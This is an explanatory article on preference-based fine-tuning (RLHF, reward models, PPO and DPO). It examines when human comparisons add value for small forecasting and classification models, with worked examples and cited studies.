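# Fine-tuning small task-specific models with human preferences: forecasting, classification and other uses outside chat

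## How preference-based fine-tuning works

Preference-based fine-tuning adjusts an already trained model using people's judgements of its outputs. A rater compares two outputs for the same input and picks the better one. After hundreds or thousands of these choices, a training algorithm shifts the model towards the kind of output raters pick. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* traces the method's fame to the release of ChatGPT, but the procedure doesn't require a chatbot. Researchers have also tried it on task-specific models, which are trained for one job, such as forecasting a shop's sales, labelling an image or translating a sentence. Many of these models are small, with at most about a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

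### Origins in simulated robots and Atari games

The method in its modern form began outside chat. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train agents on tasks whose reward, the number that a reinforcement learning algorithm is designed to increase, is hard to write down. Scrambling an egg is one of their examples. A person watched two clips of the agent, each lasting one to two seconds, and marked the better clip. A neural network learned to predict these choices by giving every moment of behaviour a score, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trained the agent to raise that score. These steps ran at the same time, so raters kept judging new behaviour.

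"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested how well agents could learn from human comparisons on tasks with a known reward, which was hidden from the agent. On eight simulated robotics tasks, about 700 comparisons brought the agents close to ones trained on the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each. In the driving game Enduro, the agent did better with human feedback than a standard algorithm did with the game's own score, because raters gave credit for any progress towards passing a car. In Qbert, it never got beyond the first level. Each result with human raters comes from a single run, so the differences between games are weak evidence. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips, for which no reward formula was available, from 900 comparisons that took under an hour of a person's time.

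### From correct answers to preference pairs

Language-model researchers adopted this design and added a stage of ordinary training before it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe the usual order in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a pretrained model trains further on inputs paired with correct answers. SFT minimizes $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ over the examples, where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives output $y$ for input $x$. This raises the probability of the correct answers. Researchers call the model a *policy* when they treat it as a rule that gives each possible output a probability.

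Next, the SFT model produces two outputs for each of many inputs, and a rater marks one as chosen and the other as rejected, forming a preference pair. Raters compare outputs instead of scoring them out of ten because, as Christiano and colleagues found, people compare more consistently than they score. In their experiments, a network trained to predict comparisons also worked much better on robotics tasks than one trained to predict the true scores, though neither was consistently better on Atari games.

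### The reward model

A few thousand pairs cannot cover every output that the policy will produce during training, so the third step fits a reward model, a network that gives any output a score. It is often a copy of the SFT model with one extra layer that returns a single number. To connect scores with choices, almost everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption that the chance of preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

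$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives forecast A a score of 3 and forecast B a score of 2. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 73%. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. The training loss for a pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. If the rater picks A, the loss is 0.31. If the rater picks B, the loss is 1.31, and the training step makes a larger update, which moves the two scores towards each other.

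The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, so scores of 103 and 102 give the same 73% probability as scores of 3 and 2. The scores therefore have no natural zero and are not in the units of the task. A reward of 3 for a forecast does not mean three dollars or three percentage points of error. The model also uses one set of scores for all raters, which cannot always represent their combined preferences. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three raters, each of whom ranks three outputs consistently. When their rankings are pooled, a two-to-one majority prefers the first output to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. The model also underestimates how often raters make mistakes in obvious cases, because its predicted error rate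 approaches zero as the score gap grows. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time.

### The penalized update

The last step changes the policy so that its outputs score higher. Left to itself, this would push the policy towards strange outputs to which the reward model happens to give high scores, so the objective includes a charge for moving away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before preference tuning:

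$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own outputs. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for including it: the reward model is accurate only for outputs like those it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. The first reason applies to any learned reward, but the second seems much weaker for a task with one right answer, where putting all the probability on a single output may be the aim.

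This objective has an exact solution. Divide it by $-\beta$, and the task becomes to minimize the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - r/\beta$. Apart from a constant, that average is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and the following distribution, and a divergence is smallest when its two arguments are equal:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

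The formula multiplies each output's probability under the reference model by exp(reward/$\beta$), then divides by the total $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. For example, suppose the reference model gives three classes probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the second class earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0. With $\beta = 1$, the second class rises from 30% to 54%. With $\beta = 0.5$ it reaches 76%, and with $\beta = 0.1$ more than 99.9%. The first and third classes keep their ratio of six to one. A class with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward, so the penalized objective can only reweight outputs to which the SFT model already gives nonzero probability.

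### REINFORCE and PPO

For a model that writes text, $Z(x)$ is infeasible to compute because it sums over every possible output, so researchers approach the optimum by trial and error. The simplest algorithm, REINFORCE, samples an output from the current policy, computes its reward minus the KL penalty, and subtracts a baseline, such as the average reward so far. The update makes the output more likely if the result is positive and less likely if it is negative. RLOO refines this by sampling several outputs for the same input and using the average reward of the others as each output's baseline. With rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6, the last output has a baseline of 2 and an advantage of 4, while the third has a baseline of 3, so its advantage is zero and it has no effect on the update.

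Taking several update steps on the same batch of samples tends to produce destructively large changes in a model. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), presented in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), is designed to limit these changes. It tracks the ratio of an output's current probability to its probability when the batch was drawn. For an output with a positive advantage, the objective gives no further credit once the ratio rises above 1.2, and for one with a negative advantage, once it falls below 0.8. The margin of 0.2 is adjustable. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, PPO with this clipping averaged 0.82. Without any clipping or penalty, the average was −0.39, largely because of one task that went very badly.

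A pretrained model may not need clipping. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) found that clipping came into play less than 5% of the time when they tuned language models, and that switching it off made little difference. A plain REINFORCE-style update beat PPO by between 3.2% and 20.3% in win rate across their datasets and models. They argue that large updates are rare because pretraining and SFT have already concentrated the probability on a few sensible continuations. PPO also needs up to four models in memory at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect. I expect the memory use to matter less below a billion parameters, but the argument for simplicity probably also applies to any small model that starts from decent SFT.

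### DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches the same objective without a reward model and without sampling. It starts from the formula for the optimum and solves it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same input. The troublesome $Z(x)$ is the same for both outputs, so it cancels. Putting what remains into the Bradley-Terry loss, with $y_c$ for the chosen output and $y_r$ for the rejected one, gives a loss in which the policy itself is the only unknown:

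$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

Training begins with the policy equal to the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and the implied chance that the chosen output is preferred is 50% for every pair. Suppose the policy then doubles the probability of the chosen output and halves that of the rejected one. With $\beta = 1$, the implied chance rises to 80%. With $\beta = 0.1$, it rises only to 53%, so training must change the probabilities much more to reach the same 80%. A low $\beta$ therefore lets the policy move further from the reference model.

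The DPO loss depends only on the margin between the two outputs. Lambert points out that both probabilities can therefore fall, as long as the rejected output's falls faster, and the lost probability then goes to outputs that no rater has judged. This cannot happen in a two-class classifier, where one probability can fall only if the other rises. Zeng and colleagues reproduce a toy case with three possible outputs. The reference model gives the third output zero probability, and the data contain a single pair, in which the first output is preferred to the second. Driving the second output's probability to zero minimizes the DPO loss, even if some of that probability moves to the third. With a separate reward model and the penalized objective, the third output's probability stays at zero.

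Studies disagree on how much this reduces performance in practice. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or outperformed PPO at sentiment control, summarization and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Zeng and colleagues cite a later comparison on dialogue, judged by GPT-4, in which PPO won 42% of the time, DPO won 30%, and the rest were ties. Ahmadian and colleagues also found that RLOO outperformed DPO. All of these comparisons used generated text, so they provide little evidence about models that return a class or a number.

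### Old outputs and current outputs

REINFORCE and PPO train on scores of the policy's current outputs, which is called *on-policy* feedback. Basic DPO trains on a fixed set of output pairs that an earlier version of the policy or another model generated before training began, so its feedback is *off-policy*.

When Christiano and colleagues collected all comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, because the agent soon moved into situations that no rater had judged. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but never to score, and played endless identical rallies. *CroCo* (2026) found a similar pattern in language models. It applied DPO to a 9-billion-parameter model, once with pairs of the model's own outputs and once with pairs from another model. Training on the model's own outputs improved results in 10 of 14 settings, while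 training on the other model's outputs added at most 1.7 points and often nothing. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) notes that human feedback is slow and expensive to collect, so developers tend to collect it once and reuse it.

Fresh outputs are not always better, though. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) compared training on a model's own outputs with training on other models' outputs over two rounds of DPO. Llama-3 gained more from its own outputs, Phi-2 gained more from other models' outputs in every setting, and Zephyr did best when the first round used other models' outputs and the second used its own. The paper interprets this as a sign that preference tuning has an early stage, when other models' outputs help more, and a later stage, when the model's own outputs help more. On this interpretation, Phi-2 was still in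 the early stage and Llama-3 was already in the later one. Lambert describes two recent open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, whose developers took the chosen outputs from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, on the theory that the contrast within a pair matters more than its origin. For a task-specific model, this suggests first checking how good the SFT model's outputs are. If both of its forecasts are usually poor, a rater's choice between them carries little information, and a pair from a better source may be more useful.

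### Where narrow tasks differ from chat

The methods described so far assume that quality is a matter of judgement and that outputs are long strings of text to which the model assigns probabilities. Either assumption can fail in a narrow task.

Often a task has a correct answer, such as next month's sales figure or the confirmed diagnosis for a scan. Once that answer is known, a program can calculate the reward from it, without a rater or a reward model. Zeng and colleagues describe the same method for language models that solve mathematics problems, including a rule-based scheme that gives 2 points for an answer that matches the known solution and deducts 1.5 for one that does not.

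The output space is also small or numerical. For a classifier with ten classes, $Z(x)$ is a sum of ten terms, and a developer can calculate the expected reward and the KL penalty exactly instead of estimating them from samples. Much of the machinery of PPO and REINFORCE exists to deal with the difficulty of estimating from samples, so such a classifier does not need it.

Many forecasting models return a single number without a probability, so $\pi(y \mid x)$ is undefined, and the KL penalty, the PPO ratio and the DPO loss can't be computed. *TimeHF* (Qi, Hu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by treating each forecast as the mean of a normal distribution with fixed variance.

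## What human raters add when the answer can be checked

When a program can calculate a reward from the correct answer, a human rater is worth paying only if they add something the data lack. A rater who looks up last month's sales and picks the closer of two forecasts adds nothing. A planner might add that running out of stock costs more than having some left over, or that a coming promotion may affect demand. In other tasks, such as deciding whether a review is favourable, there is no answer to look up, so people's judgement is the only standard available.

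### Picking the closer forecast

Suppose a model produces two forecasts of last month's sales, 90 units and 115 units, and the shop actually sold 100. The rater picks 90, because it misses by 10 and the other misses by 15. A program can make the same choice from the two forecasts, $f_A$ and $f_B$, and the outcome $y$:

$$\text{choose } A \text{ if } |f_A - y| < |f_B - y|, \text{ otherwise choose } B$$

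The choice $z$ has zero conditional entropy given the two forecasts and the outcome, $H(z \mid f_A, f_B, y) = 0$, so anyone who has those three numbers can predict the choice with certainty. Even a thousand such choices by senior experts would therefore add no information to a dataset that contains the forecasts and outcomes.

The choices alone carry much less information than the outcomes. The rater picks 90 whenever sales are below the midpoint of the two forecasts, 102.5, so someone who saw only that choice would learn only that sales were below 102.5. A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, and only when both are equally likely. If one is 90% likely beforehand, the average falls to 0.47 bits. An outcome that could be any of 1,000 equally likely whole numbers carries about 10 bits. Recovering it from choices would take at least ten comparisons, and usually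 more, because pairs sampled from a model will rarely have a midpoint that halves the remaining range.

Raters can give more than a binary choice. Lambert describes an eight-point scale that runs from a strong preference for one output to a strong preference for the other, so each answer could carry up to three bits of information. But developers usually reduce these answers to a binary choice before they train the reward model.

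Training on pairs of forecasts labelled by which was closer to the outcome might still improve a model. It adds training steps, and a comparison loss may be less sensitive to a few extreme outcomes than mean squared error (MSE), which squares every gap between forecast and outcome. Neither benefit requires a person, because a program can label the same pairs. Lambert describes developers doing this for language models by pairing a correct answer to a mathematics problem with an incorrect one. Researchers who credit experts with an improvement therefore need to compare their model with a second one trained on pairs labelled by formula.

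Raters may rank longer forecasts differently from an error formula. Suppose demand over five days is 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. One forecast has the right spike a day late, and another predicts 2 units every day. Their squared errors add up to 200 and 80, so the flat forecast has the lower MSE. A manager who has to schedule warehouse staff may well prefer the late spike. That preference reflects the manager's view of which errors matter, not any extra knowledge of demand.

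### Which errors cost more

The difference between these views is easiest to see in an ordering problem. A shop must order stock before it knows demand, which follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. Each unit it runs short costs $4, and each unsold unit costs $1. The forecast with the lowest expected MSE is 100, but the shop should order more.

Consider adding one unit to an order of $q$ units. Let $F(q)$ be the probability that demand is no higher than $q$. With probability $1 - F(q)$, a customer wants the extra unit and the shop saves 4 dollars. Otherwise the unit stays on the shelf and costs 1 dollar. Adding units pays until the two sides balance:

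$$4\,(1 - F(q)) = 1 \cdot F(q), \qquad \text{so } F(q) = \frac{4}{4+1} = 0.8$$

The best order is the 80% quantile, the level that demand stays below 80% of the time. For this distribution it is 100 + 0.842 × 20, or about 116.8 units. Ordering 100 units has an expected cost of 39.9 dollars, and ordering 116.8 reduces this to 28.0 dollars. Even with a perfect forecast of average demand, a shop that ordered exactly that amount would lose an average of about 12 dollars more than necessary each time.

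A model can learn to output this quantile directly. The quantile loss for a level $\tau$ charges shortages and surpluses at different rates:

$$L_\tau(y, q) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y - q) & \text{if } y \ge q \\ (1-\tau)\,(q - y) & \text{if } y < q \end{cases}$$

With $\tau = 0.8$, each missing unit adds 0.8 to the loss and each surplus unit adds 0.2, matching the shop's four-to-one ratio. Training needs only past outcomes and this ratio, so a person has to supply only the ratio.

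A developer could learn how much worse a missing unit is than a surplus one from comparisons. The planner sees two past orders, one 10 units short and the other 40 units over, and says which was worse. If the shortage was worse, a missing unit is more than four times as bad as a surplus one. The next pair might set 10 units short against 80 units over, to test whether the ratio is above eight. If the ratio lies somewhere between 1 and 16, each answer can halve the remaining range on a logarithmic scale. After five consistent answers, the top of the range is about 9% above the bottom.

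The shop can get the ratio by asking the planner one question, and the answer doesn't need to be very accurate. If the planner says three instead of four, the shop orders 113.5 units, at an expected cost of 28.4 dollars. If the planner says five, it orders 119.3 units, at an expected cost of 28.2 dollars. Both are within 2% of the lowest possible cost. Collecting thousands of comparisons and training a reward model on them seems like a very roundabout way to find such a simple ratio.

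Comparisons are easier to justify when the planner can't state the cost. A shortage of 5 units may be a nuisance while a shortage of 50 loses a customer, so no single cost ratio describes both. Costs may also differ between products in ways planners recognize but have never written down. Even then, fitting a formula with a few unknown costs would probably take far fewer comparisons than training a neural network.

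The planner should also see the outcomes while comparing forecasts. A planner who doesn't know the outcome may prefer a forecast of 117 to one of 100 because they expect demand of 117, or because they expect demand of 100 and worry about running out. A developer can't tell which from the preference pair. If the planner was worried about running out but the developer treats the preference as evidence about demand, the forecast will already include a margin for that risk when the ordering software adds its usual one, and the shop will order too much.

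### What planners know that the data lack

A planner who knows about next month's promotion knows something that past sales and the model's forecast don't reflect. Software produces a statistical forecast for each product, and companies have long relied on planners to adjust some of these forecasts before stock orders go out. Company records show how often the adjustments helped.

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes collected from four supply-chain companies. Human adjustments improved average accuracy in three of the four. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often made forecasts worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, and more often went in the wrong direction.

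*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier working paper on the same companies, gives a more detailed breakdown. It covers one-period-ahead forecasts at three manufacturers, which forecast monthly, and one retailer, which forecast weekly. The manufacturers adjusted between 61% and 92% of their forecasts. The retailer adjusted 14% in one product group and 8% in another. The table gives errors as a percentage of actual sales, and the means exclude the most extreme values.

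| Adjustment | Forecasts | Mean error, before → after | Median error, before → after | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 4,013 | 29.1% → 39.6% | 20.2% → 17.6% | 34.4% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 3,392 | 46.9% → 26.6% | 20.7% → 15.7% | 28.3% |
| Retailer, upward | 3,049 | 32.1% → 64.9% | 21.2% → 43.2% | 50.6% |
| Retailer, downward | 2,409 | 40.9% → 28.5% | 25.0% → 20.9% | 20.5% |

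Downward adjustments reduced the error on both measures and in both groups. The manufacturers' upward adjustments improved the typical forecast but made some forecasts so much worse that the mean error rose. The retailer's upward adjustments roughly doubled the error. Part of this contrast comes from the measure, because a forecast that is too low can miss by at most 100% of sales, while one that is too high can miss by any amount. But this doesn't affect the last column, where about half of the retailer's upward adjustments raised a forecast that was already high enough.

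The direction of those upward adjustments carried almost no information. The manufacturers' upward adjustments went in the right direction 74% of the time when they were larger than the median, compared with 55% for smaller ones. If sales were otherwise equally likely to land on either side of the software's forecast, being right 74% of the time provides about 0.17 bits of information, out of a maximum of one bit.

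The data don't support the idea that planners were right about an event and wrong only about its date. After a manufacturer's planners adjusted in the wrong direction, their next adjustment was wrong 33% of the time, and 43% of the time if it was upward. Weak software may explain part of the retailer's record. Repeating the previous week's sales gave lower errors than the retailer's software, so planners may have been reacting to poor forecasts without having any special knowledge. Fildes and colleagues also cite a study of product managers at a multinational, in which 92% of forecasters thought office politics influenced their forecasts.

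Later data lead to a similar conclusion. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were again more likely to do harm, while downward adjustments, especially large ones, usually helped. The researchers found only weak evidence that planners made good use of relevant information the software lacked. Planners seemed instead to respond to irrelevant or less useful cues. A statistical procedure that removed the planners' typical bias improved the adjusted forecasts.

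This evidence comes from planners' numerical adjustments, not from preference pairs, but I see little reason to expect the same planners to be better informed when they choose between two forecasts. A choice also doesn't record the size of an adjustment, which helped indicate whether the planner had relevant information. A developer who collects planners' choices should at least let them skip a pair when they have no particular reason to prefer either forecast.

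Even reliable knowledge has to reach the model in a usable form. Suppose a product sells 100 units in a normal week and 150 in a promotion week, and one week in ten has a promotion. If the model's inputs don't show which weeks have promotions, the forecast with the lowest MSE is 105 every week, which is 5 units too high in normal weeks and 45 too low in promotion weeks. Preference tuning can't fix this, because the model gets the same input in both kinds of week. With a promotion calendar added to its inputs, the model can learn the size of the effect from past sales alone.

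### Written corrections without retraining

Experts can also describe an error in words and correct the forecast after the model has produced it. Tiomoko, Cherkaoui and colleagues (2025) present such a system in *Human-in-the-Loop Adaptive Optimization for Improved Time Series Forecasting*, since revised and retitled *Post-Training Corrections for Improved Time-Series Forecasting* (Cherkaoui, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025). Their system keeps the forecaster frozen, whereas Qi and colleagues fine-tune the forecaster itself in TimeHF.

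The simplest correction multiplies every forecast by one number and adds another. Suppose forecasts average 90 while outcomes average 100, the variance of the forecasts is 400, and their covariance with the outcomes is 300. The best multiplier is 300/400, or 0.75, and the best addition is 100 − 0.75 × 90, or 32.5. Together they reduce the MSE by $(100-90)^2 + (400-300)^2/400$, or 125. The first term is the reduction from removing the average bias, and the second is the reduction from shrinking the spread of forecasts that vary too much. This correction can't increase the MSE on the data used to calculate the two numbers, but it may increase it on future data if conditions change.

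The full system searches through a larger set of corrections. Some rescale the peaks or troughs, and others add a trend or a constant. The system uses successive halving, which tests every candidate with limited resources, drops the worse half and gives more resources to the rest. A random search sets each correction's parameters, such as the slope of a trend. The system repeats this for five stages and applies the selected corrections one after another.

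An expert can add a candidate correction to the search by typing an instruction such as "Increase values above the 80th percentile", which a large language model turns into code. The system keeps the correction only if it lowers the error on validation data, a set of past outcomes held back from training. In one example, the generated code limits how far forecasts can rise above a threshold, and the system uses past outcomes to set both the threshold and the limit.

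This check protects users from the small, harmful adjustments that planners make, but it also blocks their most valuable knowledge. If a planner knows that a competitor will close next month and nothing similar has happened before, the validation data can't confirm the correction, so the system will probably reject it. Past outcomes already support the corrections that pass, and a wide enough automatic search might have found them without the expert. Tiomoko and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the validation data resemble the conditions of use.

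The measured gains come from the automatic corrections. In tests by Cherkaoui and colleagues on seven datasets, these corrections reduced MSE by an average of about 17% for an older forecaster called Autoformer, 4% for PatchTST, and below 1% for the other three forecasters. The human part appears as an illustration, with no average gain reported across the datasets, though the earlier version shows an example in which a written instruction lowered the error. A study could measure what the expert adds by comparing experts' instructions with ones a language model generates from the same forecasts.

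The same tests also show why someone has to choose the measure of error. On one electricity dataset, the corrections lowered the MSE but slightly increased the average absolute error, because the search had optimized only the MSE. *CastClaw* (2026) describes a later forecasting system that also accepts hypotheses and constraints in plain language and validates revisions against historical data. The paper cites evidence that poorly calibrated human corrections can reduce accuracy.

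### Labels that are a matter of judgement

The outcome eventually becomes known in all of these forecasting examples, but sentiment has no outcome to check against. One rater may call the review "does what a cheap kettle should" positive and another may call it neutral, and no later event will show which of them was right. The raters' answers add information here because no formula can produce them from the text and a known outcome.

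This is a reason to ask people, but not necessarily to ask them to compare outputs. With five classes, from very negative to very positive, a direct label carries up to 2.3 bits, while a choice between two candidate labels carries at most one. If the model offers "negative" and "very negative" for a favourable review, the rater can only pick the less wrong one. Lambert makes the same point about chat data, where the chosen answer is often only the better of those shown. With a direct label, the rater can name the right class even if the model gave it a very low probability.

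Direct labels can also capture disagreement between raters. If seven out of ten raters call a review positive and three call it neutral, supervised fine-tuning can use 70% and 30% as the target probabilities. Comparisons are more promising when the answer is a matter of degree. Two raters who agree that one review is warmer than another may still disagree on each review's score, because one rater is more generous. However, this compares two inputs, while a preference pair compares two outputs for the same input.

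Some tasks that seem to depend on judgement may have an outcome that can be checked. A retailer, for example, may want sentiment labels only to predict which customers will return a product. It could train the model on return records instead, without raters.

### Comparisons or more labels

Expert comparisons are expensive when a company buys them from a vendor. Lambert puts a smaller contract for human preference data at about $500,000, usually with weekly deliveries over six weeks. Buyers can expect to discard more of the early batches because of quality problems. These figures are for chat models, and a narrow task with a few in-house experts should cost much less. Lambert reports that many new teams avoid the expense by using judgements from AI models or ready-made reward models.

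In forecasting, the outcomes that could replace human ratings are often nearly free. One manufacturer that Fildes and colleagues studied had 296 products in the data, which amounts to 3,552 monthly outcomes a year if every product sells throughout. If a planner costs 60 dollars an hour and takes a minute for each comparison, the same number of comparisons would cost 3,552 dollars. The company would learn nothing from them if the planner simply picked the forecast closer to actual sales. The planner's time would be better spent listing coming promotions or estimating the cost of a shortage.

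For judgement tasks, labels cost money too, so the comparison is closer. If a five-class label and a choice between two classes each take a minute, the label carries up to 2.3 times as much information for the same price. The choice would need to take less than 26 seconds to match it. That is plausible for short clips or simple images, which people can compare at a glance, but less so when raters spend most of their time reading a long document or examining a scan. Both rates are upper limits, so rater error would change these numbers.

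Labels also stay useful for longer than comparisons. A label describes an input, so a team that replaces its classifier every year can reuse all its old labels. A comparison ranks two outputs and may be less useful for a new model that makes different mistakes, so the team may have to pay for new comparisons each time.

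## What a reward model contributes in a narrow task

A reward model learns from a few thousand human choices and then scores the many outputs that raters never see. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward model trained on 3,000 preference pairs. The policy, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, produced 512 outputs at each of 600 training steps, and the reward model scored all of them, about 307,000 in total. A person scoring one output a minute would need more than 5,000 hours.

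Each of those scores is an estimate of how raters would judge an output, based on the pairs they compared, rather than a new human judgement. Whether these estimates are worth having in a narrow task depends on what else could score the outputs and whether the policy could learn the same thing directly from the pairs.

### When a reward model is redundant

A reward model is unnecessary when the outcome is soon known and a formula can score any output against it. In sales forecasting, for example, the actual sales figure is enough to score every forecast the model could have made, and a reward model could at best reproduce those scores.

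A reward model that scores candidates imperfectly helps less than a perfect one would. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) simulates a system that generates several candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. If the scores have a correlation of $\rho$ with true quality, the expected gain is $\rho$ times the gain from perfect scores. With a correlation of 0.5 and 4,096 candidates, the simulated gain was 50.2% of the maximum. With four candidates whose quality is normally distributed, perfect scores would raise average quality by about 1.03 standard deviations, and scores with a correlation of 0.5 would raise it by about 0.51.

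A reward model can still help when outcomes arrive quickly. A shop that shows customers one of three product descriptions learns how well the product sold with that description, but not how it would have sold with the other two. A reward model trained on past results can estimate the other two results.

When outcomes are slow to arrive, a reward model helps only if its raters notice something that past records leave out. A lender, for example, may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. A reward model trained on old loans could score this month's decisions immediately, but it would add no information beyond that of a classifier trained on the same loans.

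A reward model is most useful when a task has no outcome to check against, plentiful inputs and expensive human judgements. A museum with 200,000 uncaptioned photographs might pay curators to compare 3,000 pairs of captions, then use a reward model to rank captions for the other photographs. Even then, the extra inputs may help less than expected. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, nearly tripled the number of inputs on which a reward model ranked a policy's summaries, and the policy barely improved. Most of the benefit in their task came from ranking new outputs for inputs already in the preference data.

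Chat developers can often use an existing reward model. The recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses an open one with 8 billion parameters and needs no new human labels, though according to the paper the reward model's scores are noisy and a higher score doesn't always mean a better response. A reward model for one museum's captions is unlikely to exist already, so the museum would have to pay people to compare captions.

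In some tasks a program can check part of the work. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a system that verifies what AI agents have done on a computer. When it has access to the machine, it inspects the screen and runs code to examine saved files, and it abstains if the evidence doesn't show whether the task succeeded. A developer of a narrow model could use a formula to score the parts of the output that a program can check, and a reward model only for the rest.

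### Why the detour can beat direct training

DPO trains the policy directly on preference pairs, so it isn't obvious why anyone would train a reward model first. A reward model is a processed version of those pairs, and processing data can't add information to it. Swamy and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions both methods produce the same policy.

Suppose that every reward the reward model can represent corresponds to a policy that the policy network can represent, and the other way round. Let $\pi_r$ be the optimal policy for reward $r$, with $\beta = 1$ and a reference model that gives every output the same probability. As in the derivation of DPO, $r(x,y)$ then equals $\log \pi_r(y \mid x)$ plus a constant that cancels in a comparison:

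$$\sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big) = \sigma\big(\log \pi_r(y_c \mid x) - \log \pi_r(y_r \mid x)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that the reward model gives to the rater's choice, and the right side is the probability that the policy implies for it. The two are equal for every pair, so the reward that best explains the choices corresponds to the policy that best explains them. Reinforcement learning would therefore find the same policy as direct training. The proof assumes that both procedures reach their exact optimum. A second version of the proof, with an ordinary reference model, also assumes that the policy network can represent the optimal policy.

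The two routes nevertheless gave different results when Swamy and colleagues tried them on summarization. The reward model and the policy started from the same SFT model and learned from the same pairs. For the indirect route, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each text, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new preference pair. Both routes used the DPO loss with the same settings, so only the training pairs differed. GPT-4o judged the summaries and preferred those from the indirect route, whose win rate was about 10 to 12 points higher across the amounts of preference data tested. The reward model also improved a policy that had already been trained with DPO on the same human choices.

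Swamy and colleagues' explanation is that judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one. A rule such as "mention the writer's question and leave out the background" is short, and a network may learn it from a few thousand pairs. A policy that follows the rule has to choose the right word at every step, in every kind of text. Direct training searches among all policies, while training a reward model first means finding a simple rule and then considering only policies that are optimal for simple rules. They prove that if the second step loses nothing, the result is the same as direct training restricted to that smaller set. The reward model's advantage is therefore that it reduces the data needed, and this advantage should disappear with unlimited pairs.

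This explanation implies that the advantage should also vanish when judging is as hard as producing. They tested this in two ways. When the summaries were only two words long, which makes producing them much simpler, the indirect route added at most about 1 point. They then made judging harder by scoring summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a human-written reference summary appear in the same order. A reward model can predict this score well only if it has in effect memorized the reference summaries, and a policy that had memorized them could copy them. The indirect route added nothing in this test. Two-word summaries may leave little room for improvement by any method, but the ROUGE-L test did leave room, since a further round of direct training still raised the score slightly.

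### Objections to the explanation

Swamy and colleagues also compared separate reward models with the implicit scores of a policy trained by DPO, which are $\beta$ times the logarithm of $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The implicit scores ranked held-out pairs less accurately, which fits the idea that the policy had to learn something harder. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, argue against that explanation. They prove that a policy's implicit scores can rank every correct output above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ even if the total probability of correct outputs rises by at most a factor of $\exp(\delta/\beta)$. If $\delta = \beta$, that factor is about 2.7, so a policy that started with one correct answer in a million attempts could rank every pair correctly and still produce fewer than three in a million.

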